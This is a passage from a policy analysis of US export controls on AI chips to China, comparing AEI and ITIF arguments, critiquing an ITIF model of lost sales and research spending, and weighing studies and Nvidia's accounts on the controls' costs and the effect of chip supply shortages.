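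Finally, other countries could start to use Chinese chips, even on a small scale, and build their software around them. Miller found little sign of this, and he thought American chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with security controls, made it less likely. His case for denial is therefore specific to China, and like ITIF, he wants American chips in most other markets.

### Fedasiuk on production and foreign markets

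Fedasiuk and Torres cite Fedasiuk's February 2026 AEI working paper, *China's Transition to Scalable Intelligence*, for the three bottlenecks in chip production. Solving one bottleneck only moves the shortage to the next, so the shortage can persist even if China makes rapid progress on one component. This supports the claim that the shortage will last. It also means a forecast based on a single component can badly overstate how many chips China will finish.

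In the Faster, Please! interview, Fedasiuk discussed a newer AEI report, *Voltcraft*, which estimates how much compute each country will produce and where companies will install it. He said the American-led industry now makes about 20 times as much compute as China, and that by 2028 it could be making eight times as many "chipsets" and China could be meeting a third of its own demand. The two ratios may not be directly comparable, because one is for compute and the other seems to be for chips. If American chips remain faster, an eightfold lead in chips would be a larger lead in compute. Fedasiuk warned that the result depends on whether analysts count chips, the electricity they draw or the calculations they can perform.

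He worries most about what China will do once it has more chips than it needs. He expects Beijing to do as it did with electric vehicles, solar cells and steel, subsidising production until Chinese companies can undercut everyone else, then raising prices once competitors have gone. He thinks this could happen with high-end compute in the next 10 to 20 years. He compares the danger to the spread of Huawei's 5G equipment, which he says gave China's intelligence services enormous opportunities to collect information.

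Fedasiuk therefore wants the United States to supply other countries with chips during the years when China is short of them. He suggests partners in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, Japan, and a few other developed economies with reliable power, provided they can keep the chips out of Chinese hands. He would prefer American cloud companies to build and partly run the data centres, which would also help with the US electricity shortage. He is willing to serve Singapore before some customers in Iowa. Congress faced a similar choice in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act. By his account, the bill was meant to put American buyers first, but its sponsors later changed it to help American cloud companies build abroad.

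Part of this reasoning resembles ITIF's. Fedasiuk says that developers who learn to program American chips are more likely to build on American AI software, and ITIF also wants foreign customers tied to American technology. They disagree about whether those customers should include China. Fedasiuk says American companies are now in a seller's market and have to choose whom to supply. If he is right, supplying a Chinese company means turning away a buyer in Singapore or Japan.

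Miller and Fedasiuk recommend similar policies despite very different views of AI. Miller doubts that a sudden leap is coming, while Fedasiuk says AGI already exists and describes recent progress as a "fast takeoff", a term for a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. Fedasiuk also accepts that a race to develop the most capable model could matter more than anything else. But both consider it very important who can install the most compute around the world, so the case for denial still holds if either of them is wrong about AGI.

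Rosen is more hopeful about China. He relayed a witness's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. But he also took up AI researcher Cameron Berg's argument that language models could weaken the Communist Party's control of information. European researchers had removed the censorship from a DeepSeek model and found that it answered freely on subjects Beijing had tried to suppress. Berg thinks American models available inside China would have an even stronger effect. His argument supports letting Chinese people use American AI, which does not require selling China chips. Klon Kitchen, a nonresident senior fellow at AEI, instead emphasizes deterring cyberattacks by holding governments responsible for attacks launched from their territory.

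### The objection that denial guarantees Huawei a market

Denying China advanced chips also removes Huawei's strongest competitor, so Chinese companies that would have chosen Nvidia have to buy domestic chips. ITIF concluded in December 2025 that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted", because Beijing prefers that its companies buy domestic chips, even worse ones. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) also predicted that the restrictions would push China to develop its own chips more effectively.

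An article in Lawfare that criticises Fedasiuk by name adds that chip scarcity makes Chinese companies depend more on the state for resources and gives them a stronger reason to follow its priorities. It argues that tighter controls therefore strengthen the incentives behind China's effort to catch up.

The AEI scholars answer that Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips before the controls and would keep trying without them. Miller's estimate of Chinese chip subsidies goes back to 2014. Fedasiuk's examples include solar cells, which China came to dominate without an American export ban to provoke it. Researchers at other institutes who favour strict controls make the same argument. CNAS (2025) says Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia long before Washington restricted the company's exports. It describes a pattern in which Beijing makes foreign suppliers give up their trade secrets,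 builds up domestic competitors and then displaces the foreign companies, first in China and later abroad. If that is right, selling more chips would only postpone Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market.

As evidence for this answer, FDD quotes China's Five-Year Plan for 2021–2025, which called for progress in advanced storage technology and in newer chip materials such as silicon carbide. The plan came before the broad controls of October 2022 but after the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it may have been partly a response to American pressure. The state investment fund of 2014 is stronger evidence because it predates the Huawei measures too.

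Even the best of this evidence concerns the government's intentions, not those of Chinese companies, many of which preferred Nvidia before the controls. ITIF can reasonably say that the ban settled this disagreement in Beijing's favour. But Beijing can also do that without American help, by banning foreign chips from data centres or objecting to purchases of the H200. If, as ITIF says, Beijing prefers domestic chips even when they are worse, then ITIF's remedy of resuming sales may not bring back much competition.

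The AEI case for denying China chips also relies on controlling chipmaking equipment, because a guaranteed market is worth little to Huawei while its suppliers cannot make enough chips to meet demand. If Chinese factories can keep buying capable machines, the extra demand created by the chip controls will help pay for those machines, and ITIF's objection becomes much stronger. Fedasiuk and Torres pressed for tighter equipment controls in their April 2026 report.

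### Enforcement and Chinese leverage

Scissors doubts that the United States is serious about its existing export controls. At an AEI event in July 2025, he said that no company had been punished severely enough to deter others from evading the rules, and that "without enforcement, the rules don't matter". Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese May Have Gained Export Control Leverage Over US, Expert Says* reports that he blamed both parties, saying that the Biden administration did too little to control foundational technologies and that Trump prefers tariffs to export controls. He called Nvidia the most prominent example of a company that had worked hard to get around the controls without consequences. Heavier penalties would deter illegal sales, but not sales of chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the published limits.

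Scissors and Miller also differ over how much evasion matters. Miller wants stronger action against smuggling but thinks the amounts are too small to change the balance between the United States and China. Scissors considers the rules meaningless unless companies fear breaking them. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called smuggling pervasive at a hearing described by Rosen (2026) in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Smuggling can be pervasive and still supply only a small share of China's compute, so his description does not contradict Miller's view.

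Scissors was also concerned that China had gained the power to stop new controls. In 2025 it withheld shipments of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Under a deal the two governments reached in June, the Trump administration lifted controls on several American suppliers of chip-design software. Scissors said he thought Chinese leverage had ended the United States' ability to do anything meaningful on export controls. Feith, who was on the same panel, disagreed. He said Washington could still restrict many exports that are crucial to Beijing, including in semiconductors, and that the greater danger was American officials believing they had lost the upper hand. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China to retaliate against the tighter equipment controls they propose, and foresee serious friction with the Netherlands, but they think the controls are worth it.

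Some later events support Scissors's prediction. The administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, but Feith notes that it reversed course in July and approved the H200 in December. Chinese pressure may explain the reversal and the approval, but officials could also have accepted ITIF's commercial arguments. The prediction looks too sweeping, however, because CNAS reports that BIS issued an interim rule in November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

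## ITIF's economic model of lost sales and research spending

ITIF's revenue argument depends on how much American chipmakers would lose without China and how much research that money pays for. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that if American firms sold no chips to China, they would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. This scenario, which she calls full decoupling, covers every kind of semiconductor, from AI chips to sensors. Long says that it is hypothetical and that Washington has so far imposed only limited controls. Beijing could also cause part of the loss. It barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure in 2023, and Micron reportedly intends to stop supplying server chips to China.

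### The arithmetic

Long takes most of her inputs from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025), a statistical summary by the American chipmakers' trade group. Worldwide chip sales came to $630.5 billion in 2024. China accounted for 24 percent of that, or $151.3 billion, and American firms supplied 50.7 percent of China's demand. Multiplying the last two figures gives the sales at stake:

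$151.3 billion × 50.7% = $76.7 billion

American firms sold about $318 billion of chips worldwide that year, so China provided 24 percent of their revenue. Long multiplies the lost sales by 17.7 percent, her figure for the share of revenue that American chip firms spend on research, and gets $13.6 billion in lost research spending. She assumes that jobs fall in proportion to sales, so losing 24 percent of sales eliminates 24 percent of the industry's 345,000 American jobs, and that each job lost eliminates another 5.7 elsewhere in the economy.

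Three milder scenarios remove 50, 25 or 10 percent of sales to China. The 10 percent case represents a ban on sales to companies on the Entity List.

| Scenario | Lost sales | Lost research | Lost chip industry jobs | Lost jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 83,000 | 475,000 |
| 50 percent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 42,000 | 237,000 |
| 25 percent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 21,000 | 119,000 |
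| Entity List (10 percent) | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | 8,000 | 47,000 |

Long assumes these percentages rather than deriving them from a rule. She reasons that Washington will start with named companies and a few key products, then gradually extend its controls to all chips. The other figures in the table are proportional to these percentages.

Two of the inputs are questionable, though both make the estimate lower. Long's 24 percent comes from one page of the Factbook, but the chart on another page that gives the American share as 50.7 percent puts China's market at $185.1 billion. With that larger market, the lost sales would be $94 billion. Long also takes American research spending to be 17.7 percent of sales, from a European Union comparison reproduced in the Factbook, which gives a total of only $56.2 billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts it at $70.0 billion, or 22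 percent of sales. At 22 percent, full decoupling would cut research spending by about $17 billion. The fall would still be 24 percent, because it depends only on China's share of American sales.

### Who would take over the sales

In the model, foreign firms pick up every sale that American firms lose. For each type of chip, Long starts from the countries' shares of the world market in 2022, as given by Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a joint report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association. She removes the United States and scales up the other shares until they add up to 100 percent. Each country's gain is then:

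lost American sales × country's share ÷ (100% − American share)

For example, logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, made up 34 percent of world chip sales in 2024. Long assumes the same mix in China, which gives Chinese demand of $51.8 billion and American sales of $26.3 billion. American firms held 65 percent of the world logic market, and other countries' firms held 35 percent. Taiwanese firms held 11 percent, so they receive 11/35 of the lost sales, or $8.3 billion. European firms receive 9/35, or $6.8 billion, Chinese firms 5/35, or $3.8 billion, and Japanese firms 4/35, or $3.0 billion. South Korea and the rest of the world get about $2.3 billion each.

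Long acknowledges an inconsistency in this example. She applies the 50.7 percent American share of China's market to every type of chip, although American firms hold 65 percent of the world market in logic and only 25 percent in memory. This makes the division among countries much less certain than the total. If American firms' share in China matched their world share for each type, the total loss would barely change, at about $73 billion, but South Korea's gain would fall from $21 billion to about $13 billion, because most of it comes from memory.

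Across all types of chips, South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, European Union firms $15.3 billion, Taiwanese firms $14.1 billion and Japanese firms $12.3 billion. Chinese firms gain only $9.1 billion, or 12 percent of what American firms lose. That fits poorly with ITIF's claim that broad controls mainly help China's own industry. Long writes that China's chipmakers especially would benefit in the long run, yet in her ten-year table they gain $10.8 billion out of $91.1 billion, again 12 percent. The share cannot rise, because she applies the same growth rate to every country's gain.

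ITIF could reply that $9 billion is a large gain for Chinese firms, whose sales of $28.4 billion would grow by about a third, compared with roughly 15 percent for South Korean firms. Dividing the lost sales according to 2022 market shares also ignores Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers, so the real gain could be well above $9 billion. That is a reason to doubt the model's figure, but the model provides no evidence for a larger one.

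Long assumes that the other countries' gains add up exactly to the American loss, so controls never leave China short of chips. An earlier industry study, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan 2020), gives reason to doubt this. It found established suppliers outside the United States for a little over 70 percent of Chinese demand, which leaves almost 30 percent without an established non-American supplier.

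Long also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, although it has already used the rule to restrict sales by TSMC and South Korean memory makers. Foreign firms can freely replace American sensors or ordinary processors, but not the most advanced AI chips. The model cannot be used to weigh the compute that China loses as a result against the cost to American firms.

### The projections for five and ten years

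Long then projects the effects of a single, complete break five and ten years ahead. She assumes that American sales to China grow at their average rate for 2020–24, which her results imply was about 1.7 percent a year. She also assumes that the world market grows at its average rate for 2005–24, about 5.6 percent a year.

| | 2024 | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sales lost | $77 billion | $84 billion | $91 billion |
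| American research lost | $14 billion | $15 billion | $17 billion |
| American share of China's market, no decoupling | 51% | 31% | 26% |
| American share of world market, no decoupling | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| American share of world market, full decoupling | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| Chinese firms' share of world market, no decoupling | 4.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Chinese firms' share of world market, full decoupling | 5.9% | 7.5% | 7.3% |

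Long does not print the 31 percent in the third row, but it follows from her scenarios. If losing half their Chinese sales leaves American firms with 15.7 percent of China's market after five years, they would have had about 31 percent without any decoupling. That is down from 51 percent in 2024, although her text describes the case without decoupling as one of "stable U.S. market share".

The reason is in her appendix. For 2024, she uses China's actual share of world demand, 24 percent. For later years, she uses China's average share over the previous ten years, which her tables imply was about 32 percent. This switch makes the Chinese market a third larger while American sales there stay at $77 billion, so the American share immediately drops to about 38 percent. Slow growth in American sales then lowers it to 31 percent after five years and 26 percent after ten.

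Long holds the American share of the world market at 48 percent, also a ten-year average. For both figures to be true, American firms would have to raise their share outside China from 50 percent in 2024 to about 56 percent five years later, which she gives no reason to expect.

The mismatch makes the projected loss smaller. If American firms kept 51 percent of a Chinese market that stayed at 24 percent of world demand, the loss after five years would be about $100 billion, not $84 billion. The projection also weakens ITIF's case because, in it, American firms lose much of their position in China even if Washington adds no further controls.

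Some of that decline may come from the controls already in place. The Semiconductor Industry Association attributes the fall in shipments to China since 2022 partly to export controls, and Long's growth rate for 2020–24 includes those years. Her starting figure of $77 billion is what American firms still sold in China in 2024, two years after the October 2022 rules, so it leaves out any sales they had already lost. Her estimate therefore covers only the cost of further decoupling.

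ITIF argues that the damage will compound because less research leads to worse chips and then to lower sales. Its model includes the effect of lost sales on research, but not the effect of lost research on later sales. As a result, full decoupling in the model lowers the American share of the world market by 10 percentage points after five years and by only 8 after ten. The projected job losses grow faster than the lost sales that supposedly cause them. Each lost chip job corresponds to about $920,000 in lost sales in 2024 but only $780,000 ten years later, although the industry's productivity has more than doubled since 2001.

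The chip market has already outgrown these projections. LaRocca (2026) reports worldwide sales of $795.6 billion for 2025 in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* and cites an industry forecast of $1.5 trillion for 2026. Long's growth rate implies a world market of about $830 billion after five years and $1.1 trillion after ten. American firms sold $425 billion of chips in 2025, more than the $396 billion she expected them to sell after five years without decoupling. Her dollar figures for later years are therefore of little use as forecasts, although a larger market could mean larger losses.

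### Research budgets, other buyers and the scope of the controls

Long considers it conservative to hold research spending at a constant share of revenue because, she writes, that share generally falls when revenue does. The industry's own data suggest the opposite. American chip firms spent a larger share of their revenue on research when sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and the Semiconductor Industry Association describes research spending as consistently high regardless of the sales cycle.

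Research spending also grew more slowly than sales in the boom of 2025, when American sales rose 34 percent and research spending rose 10 percent, from $70.0 billion to the $76.8 billion that LaRocca reports. Research spending therefore rose by about 6 cents for each extra dollar of sales, compared with nearly 18 cents in Long's model. One year of rapid growth is limited evidence of how companies would respond to lost sales, since they need time to hire engineers. A company may also protect its research through a recession that it expects to end, but cut it after permanently losing a market. Even so, $14 billion looks more like a high estimate of the first-year effect than a cautious one.

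In the model, American firms also cannot replace Chinese customers, even for scarce AI chips. Firms could find new buyers for some ordinary chips too. The Factbook counts chips by where electronics makers buy them, so its Chinese market includes chips for phones and computers that factories in China assemble for export. If that assembly moved to Vietnam or Mexico, some of the chip sales would move with it. American firms' total sales rose by $107 billion in 2025, more than the whole amount at stake in the model. They might have sold even more with better access to China, but losing Chinese sales does not necessarily reduce total revenue or research.

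The model differs most from actual policy in the range of products it covers. Memory, analog chips, sensors and other products make up most of the $77 billion in sales, and American firms can still sell many of these in China. Even a ban on every chip in Long's main logic category would remove only $26 billion, about a third of the total. Her 10 and 25 percent scenarios are closer to the existing controls, and in them research spending falls by $1.4 billion to $3.4 billion, or 2 to 6 percent. Long nonetheless concludes from the full-decoupling results that Washington should keep semiconductor controls "to a minimum".

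The smaller scenarios may still understate what the AI chip controls cost. The United States had already banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China by 2024, so that year's sales don't show how many chips Chinese companies would have bought during an AI boom. An estimate for AI chips alone would need to start from Chinese demand and the number of chips TSMC could make.

### Earlier estimates

Six years earlier, ITIF's *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (lead author Stephen Ezell, 2019) had put the loss much lower, at $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years, with 18,000 to 74,000 jobs at risk. BIS was then considering controls on a list of emerging technologies, and ITIF calculated what would happen if exports of these fell by 5, 10 or 20 percent. The assumed cut determines the result, as in Long's model, and the top of the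 range is four times the bottom because 20 percent is four times 5 percent.

The 2019 range works out to roughly $3 billion to $11 billion a year, compared with Long's $77 billion. The estimates are compatible because the 2019 one covers a modest reduction across several technologies, while Long's covers the total loss of one country's chip market. ITIF's *Why Limiting U.S. Tech Exports to Chinese Companies Like Huawei* overextends the 2019 estimate by citing it as evidence against that year's Huawei ban. The $11 billion that Huawei spent on American components in 2018, which the commentary also cites, is more useful for that purpose. Huawei alone bought more that year than Long's Entity List scenario removes for all listed companies combined, although her 2024 baseline follows five years of restrictions on Huawei.

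The BCG study by Varas and Varadarajan, which the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned, comes closest to Long's result. They estimated that a complete ban on chip sales to Chinese customers would cut American firms' annual revenue by $83 billion, from $226 billion to $143 billion, within three to five years. Research spending would fall by 30 to 60 percent, or $12 billion to $24 billion. Long cites the study as corroboration but mentions only the bottom of that range.

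The totals are similar, but $83 billion was 37 percent of American chip revenue in 2018, while $77 billion was 24 percent in 2024. BCG also left out chips that foreign companies buy for their factories in China, which should have made its estimate smaller, so the estimate seems to include more than direct sales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling* repeats the $83 billion as the cost of losing all sales to China, yet gives the value of those sales in 2019 as $70.5 billion. BCG warned of a spiral in which lower research spending leads to further losses, and those losses may account for some of the difference. The two estimates are not independent, because Long relies on the trade association for her market figures and on its joint report with BCG for the division of lost sales.

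Washington never imposed a complete ban, so no one can check the $83 billion against events. But BCG also forecast the effects of the restrictions in place in early 2020, mainly the Entity List. It expected Chinese manufacturers to switch suppliers as a precaution, costing American firms 55 percent of their revenue from Chinese customers and reducing their share of the world market from 48 to 40 percent. Long's Entity List scenario assumes a loss of only 10 percent. Washington later tightened the restrictions considerably, but the American share still rose to 50.4 percent in 2024 and 53.4 percent in 2025, the highest since 1984.

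## What company accounts and statistical studies show about the cost to US firms

Long's $77 billion figure is the cost of a complete break with China, which never happened. Washington imposed narrower controls, which have had years to affect sales, jobs and research budgets. Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American suppliers lost revenue and cut jobs after BIS put their Chinese customers on a control list. But CSIS found no fall in research spending at leading chip companies. Nvidia has more than tripled its quarterly revenue in two years while selling almost no AI chips to China for much of that time.

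### Suppliers to listed Chinese organisations

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two smaller lists, one of military end users and one of buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not verify. They found 732 organisations, about a third of them universities and institutes, and used a commercial database of business relationships to find the American companies supplying them. Their share-price analysis covers 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 publicly traded suppliers. Most affected suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery.

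The authors measured the effect on the business itself by comparing affected suppliers with American companies that were of similar size, worked in the same industry and also exported to China, but had no customer on a list. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. Tariffs or a weak Chinese economy should have hurt both groups, so a gap that opened after a listing was probably due to the control.

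| Measure | Affected suppliers compared with similar firms |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6 percent lower |
| Employees | 6.6 percent fewer |
| Operating profit, relative to assets | Lower by a quarter of its usual level |
| Number of customers | About 13 percent fewer |
| Term loans from large banks | About 47 percent lower |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Suppliers' share prices also fell in the 20 days after an announcement, by 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. The authors multiply this loss by 156 to get their total of about $130 billion, so the total combines many separate listings over 12 years. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* mistakenly attributes the whole amount to the controls of 7 October 2022. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 8 percent after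 that announcement and later recovered.

Suppliers also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often, perhaps because they feared further listings or illegal resale. They took on fewer new Chinese customers too. Crosignani and colleagues put that decline at 60 to 68 percent, but their coefficients imply only 38 to 41 percent. Over the next three years, suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States, allied Asian countries or the European Union.

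These results support ITIF's claims that controls reduce American firms' revenue and that the firms struggle to find other buyers. Some evidence also suggests that competitors take over the sales. Listed Chinese firms formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Companies in allied countries that already sold to these Chinese firms saw their revenue rise by about 14 to 17 percent. But the number of suppliers does not show whether the replacement products were as good.

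The study did not measure research spending. Capital spending held up, which the authors take as a sign that the controls did not greatly change suppliers' long-term investment opportunities. The authors left 17 of the 156 suppliers out of the main comparison because those suppliers' shares had reacted most to a later listing. Excluding them makes a finding of harm more likely, although the authors report similar, less precise results with all the suppliers included.

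The larger problem for ITIF is that the study, which is the best statistical evidence of harm, covers a kind of control that ITIF accepts. The study examines listings of particular organisations, and ITIF's December 2025 proposal would keep the ban on selling chips to organisations on the Entity List while dropping most limits on other Chinese buyers. Most of the data also predate the China-wide limits on AI chips.

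Macchiavelli, one of the authors, calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" in *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate published by CSIS, arguing that they reduce American leverage and make China more independent. He acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much controls speed up Chinese innovation. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that controls reduce sales, but that American firms' position relative to their competitors matters more. They want allies to adopt the same controls so that foreign companies cannot take the business. Allied suppliers' revenue gains suggest that this concern is justified.

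### Research spending at 30 chip companies

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* directly examines the research budgets ITIF is concerned about. CSIS used transcripts of investor calls to identify which of the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024 had reported an effect from the Huawei listing of 2019 or the controls of October 2022. It used the remaining companies as a comparison group and compared each group's research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after the controls.

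After the Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30 percent in both groups. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After October 2022, affected companies raised research spending by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent. CSIS could not yet compare patents for the later period, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing. CSIS found no executive who said in the calls after the Huawei listing that the controls had reduced innovation.

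The gap between 68 and 27 percent does not mean that controls encourage research. CSIS gives four other possible explanations. One is that the October 2022 rules applied to suppliers of AI data centres just before their business boomed. The others are government subsidies, continued cooperation with innovative American and Taiwanese customers, and the large profits of companies that dominate their markets.

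The method has weaknesses too. CSIS did not match companies by size or type of business. Its 2024 list of companies leaves out any that had already dropped out of the index, perhaps because they were doing badly. Executives also have an incentive to sound confident when talking to investors. The study is good evidence that research budgets did not collapse, but weak evidence of how large they would have been without the controls.

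Both studies can be right because they measured different things. The New York Fed study compared affected suppliers with similar firms, and a supplier can fall behind its competitors while still growing. CSIS measured growth in research spending, which a company can maintain after losing revenue if it is profitable enough. The New York Fed sample also includes many companies with little connection to AI, and its accounting data end in 2022, while CSIS follows leading chip companies into the AI boom. To test ITIF's claim properly, economists would need to combine the two approaches by comparing research spending at closely matched companies.

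CSIS's *Collateral Damage* warns of a "death spiral" of falling sales and research, much as BCG did. Neither the CSIS study nor the New York Fed study found one. Capital spending held steady in the New York Fed data, and research spending rose in the CSIS data.

### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts are the most direct evidence on AI chips, because data centres provide more than 90 percent of its revenue. Its annual filing, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, assigns revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters. Revenue from customers based in China, including Hong Kong, doubled from $12.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2024 to $25.0 billion the next year, then fell to $19.7 billion in the year ending January 2026. Nvidia's total revenue rose from $60.9 billion to $130.5 billion and then $215.9 billion over the same period, so China's share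 fell from 20 percent to 9 percent.

These figures cover every Nvidia product, and a Chinese server maker's purchases count as sales to China even if the servers go to another country. Sales of AI chips to China fell much further. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which left Nvidia with unsold stock and orders it had already placed with suppliers. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion and recorded one of $4.5 billion.

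Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned nothing from H20 sales to China in the quarter to July 2025 and almost nothing from data centre chip sales there in the next quarter. H20 licences granted in August 2025 eventually brought in only about $60 million.

The H20 charge was larger than Nvidia's whole research budget for the same quarter. If a sudden loss of Chinese business forces a chip designer to cut research, a cut at Nvidia should have appeared soon afterwards.

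| Quarter ending | Revenue | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $3.4 billion | 9.7% |
| April 2025 (H20 charge) | $44.1 billion | $4.0 billion | 9.1% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $4.3 billion | 9.2% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $4.7 billion | 8.3% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 7.7% |

The figures come from Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025) and *Form 10-Q* (2026); those for July 2025 were calculated by subtraction. Nvidia's research spending rose in both quarters after the charge. In the year to April 2026, it grew by about 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. That is close to the rate for the whole American chip industry in 2025 and about a third of the rate in Long's model.

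Nvidia has continued to grow since, reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Operating expenses, mostly research, rose 57 percent to $9.2 billion. The company also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses.

Nvidia might have done even better with full access to China. If Chinese customers had kept their 19 percent share of its revenue in the year to January 2026, without reducing sales to anyone else, its revenue would have been about $27 billion higher. Its research spending would have been $1.7 billion higher at 6 cents per extra dollar of revenue, or $4.8 billion higher at Long's 17.7 percent. But Nvidia could have paid for either increase by buying back fewer of its own shares, on which it spent $14.1 billion in the quarter of the H20 charge alone.

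Few companies have that much cash. The suppliers in the New York Fed study faced lower profits and tighter bank lending at the same time, so a lost sale was more likely to limit their research spending.

Early losses on chipmaking equipment were modest. American sales of this equipment to China fell from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator figures cited in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. CSIS suggests that Chinese factories partly made up for the barred purchases by buying more of the older tools that the rules still allowed. Exports were lower still in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Equipment makers also kept TSMC and other leading chip manufacturers as customers, which CSIS considers important for their research.

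Chinese retaliation may also cost US firms money. CSIS writes that Beijing's restrictions on Micron in May 2023 probably contributed to a 49 percent fall in the company's revenue that fiscal year. But the fiscal year ended in August, about three months later, so the restrictions can explain only a small part of the fall.

### When every chip finds a buyer

The $27 billion estimate of lost revenue holds only if Nvidia had enough chips to supply Chinese customers in addition to its other customers. If it did not, the controls mostly changed who got the chips, and Nvidia lost little revenue.

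In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August 2026, chief financial officer Colette Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of the business in the next fiscal year, but Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supplies. On this year's expected revenue of about $424 billion, the difference is roughly $127 billion, five times what Chinese customers spent in the year to January 2025. Nvidia expects the supply shortage to last at least until January 2028.

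*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, examines what this means for H200 sales to China. The question matters legally because the BIS rule of January 2026 requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not reduce the supply for American customers. IFP treats chips in stock separately from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

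IFP finds little public evidence that selling existing stock to China would deprive American customers. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and demand for new chips of that generation had collapsed, with recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together falling from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. American companies might still have wanted the H200 at the price reportedly offered to China, about $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on the open market. The cloud rental price of an H200 had also risen during 2025, from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00.

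New production is different. IFP finds strong evidence that it would take capacity from American customers, because TSMC's advanced production, HBM and packaging were all short in 2026:

- TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3 nm wafers was three times what it could supply.
- All three big HBM makers had sold their whole output for 2026.
- Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory.
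- Nvidia had reportedly cancelled every new gaming chip planned for the year.

The H200 uses an older TSMC process than Nvidia's newest chips, but TSMC says the two processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools. Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips in March 2026 while waiting for Beijing to approve imports.

IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, a more advanced Nvidia chip. Both use the same kind of memory stack, but an H200 needs six and a B200 needs eight. Because the B200 is much faster, each H200 made for China would deprive other customers of about 1.7 times the computing power that China gained. This is an upper estimate, since it assumes that memory makers cannot increase production and that memory is what limits Nvidia's output. Not all the displaced buyers would be American, since customers based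 in the United States provided 69 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026.

The shortage weakens ITIF's argument about research funding, because Nvidia can usually earn more by using its capacity for newer chips. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue, and Kress said they lowered its profit margin. If Nvidia sold more H200s to China in place of newer chips, it could have less money for research.

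Finished chips are an exception, because once Nvidia has made chips that few others want, a ban on selling them to China causes a real loss, as it did with the H20. At $27,000 each, the 700,000 unsold H200s would have brought in about $19 billion. Sudden rule changes therefore cost American companies more than limits announced early enough for them to change their production plans.

### When the shortage ends

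ITIF can reply that shortages in the chip industry do not last. Manufacturers build more factories, customers get the chips they ordered, and sellers have to compete for buyers again. Losing the Chinese market would then hurt Nvidia much more than it does now.

Some of the current demand for Nvidia's products also depends on Nvidia's own money. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies, and it expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from AI companies it supports with investments or guarantees. If these companies grow less than expected, the shortage could end sooner than Nvidia expects. Nvidia would still have obligations to its suppliers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts these at $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier.

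The loss of Chinese developers could last longer. A developer who builds AI software with CUDA has a reason to buy Nvidia's next chip, because moving to another system takes time and money. If Chinese developers spend the years of shortage learning Huawei's software, they may not return when Nvidia has chips to spare. This loss would not appear in any of the research figures yet. It would appear later as weaker sales in China, and perhaps in other countries that adopt Chinese models and the chips they run on.

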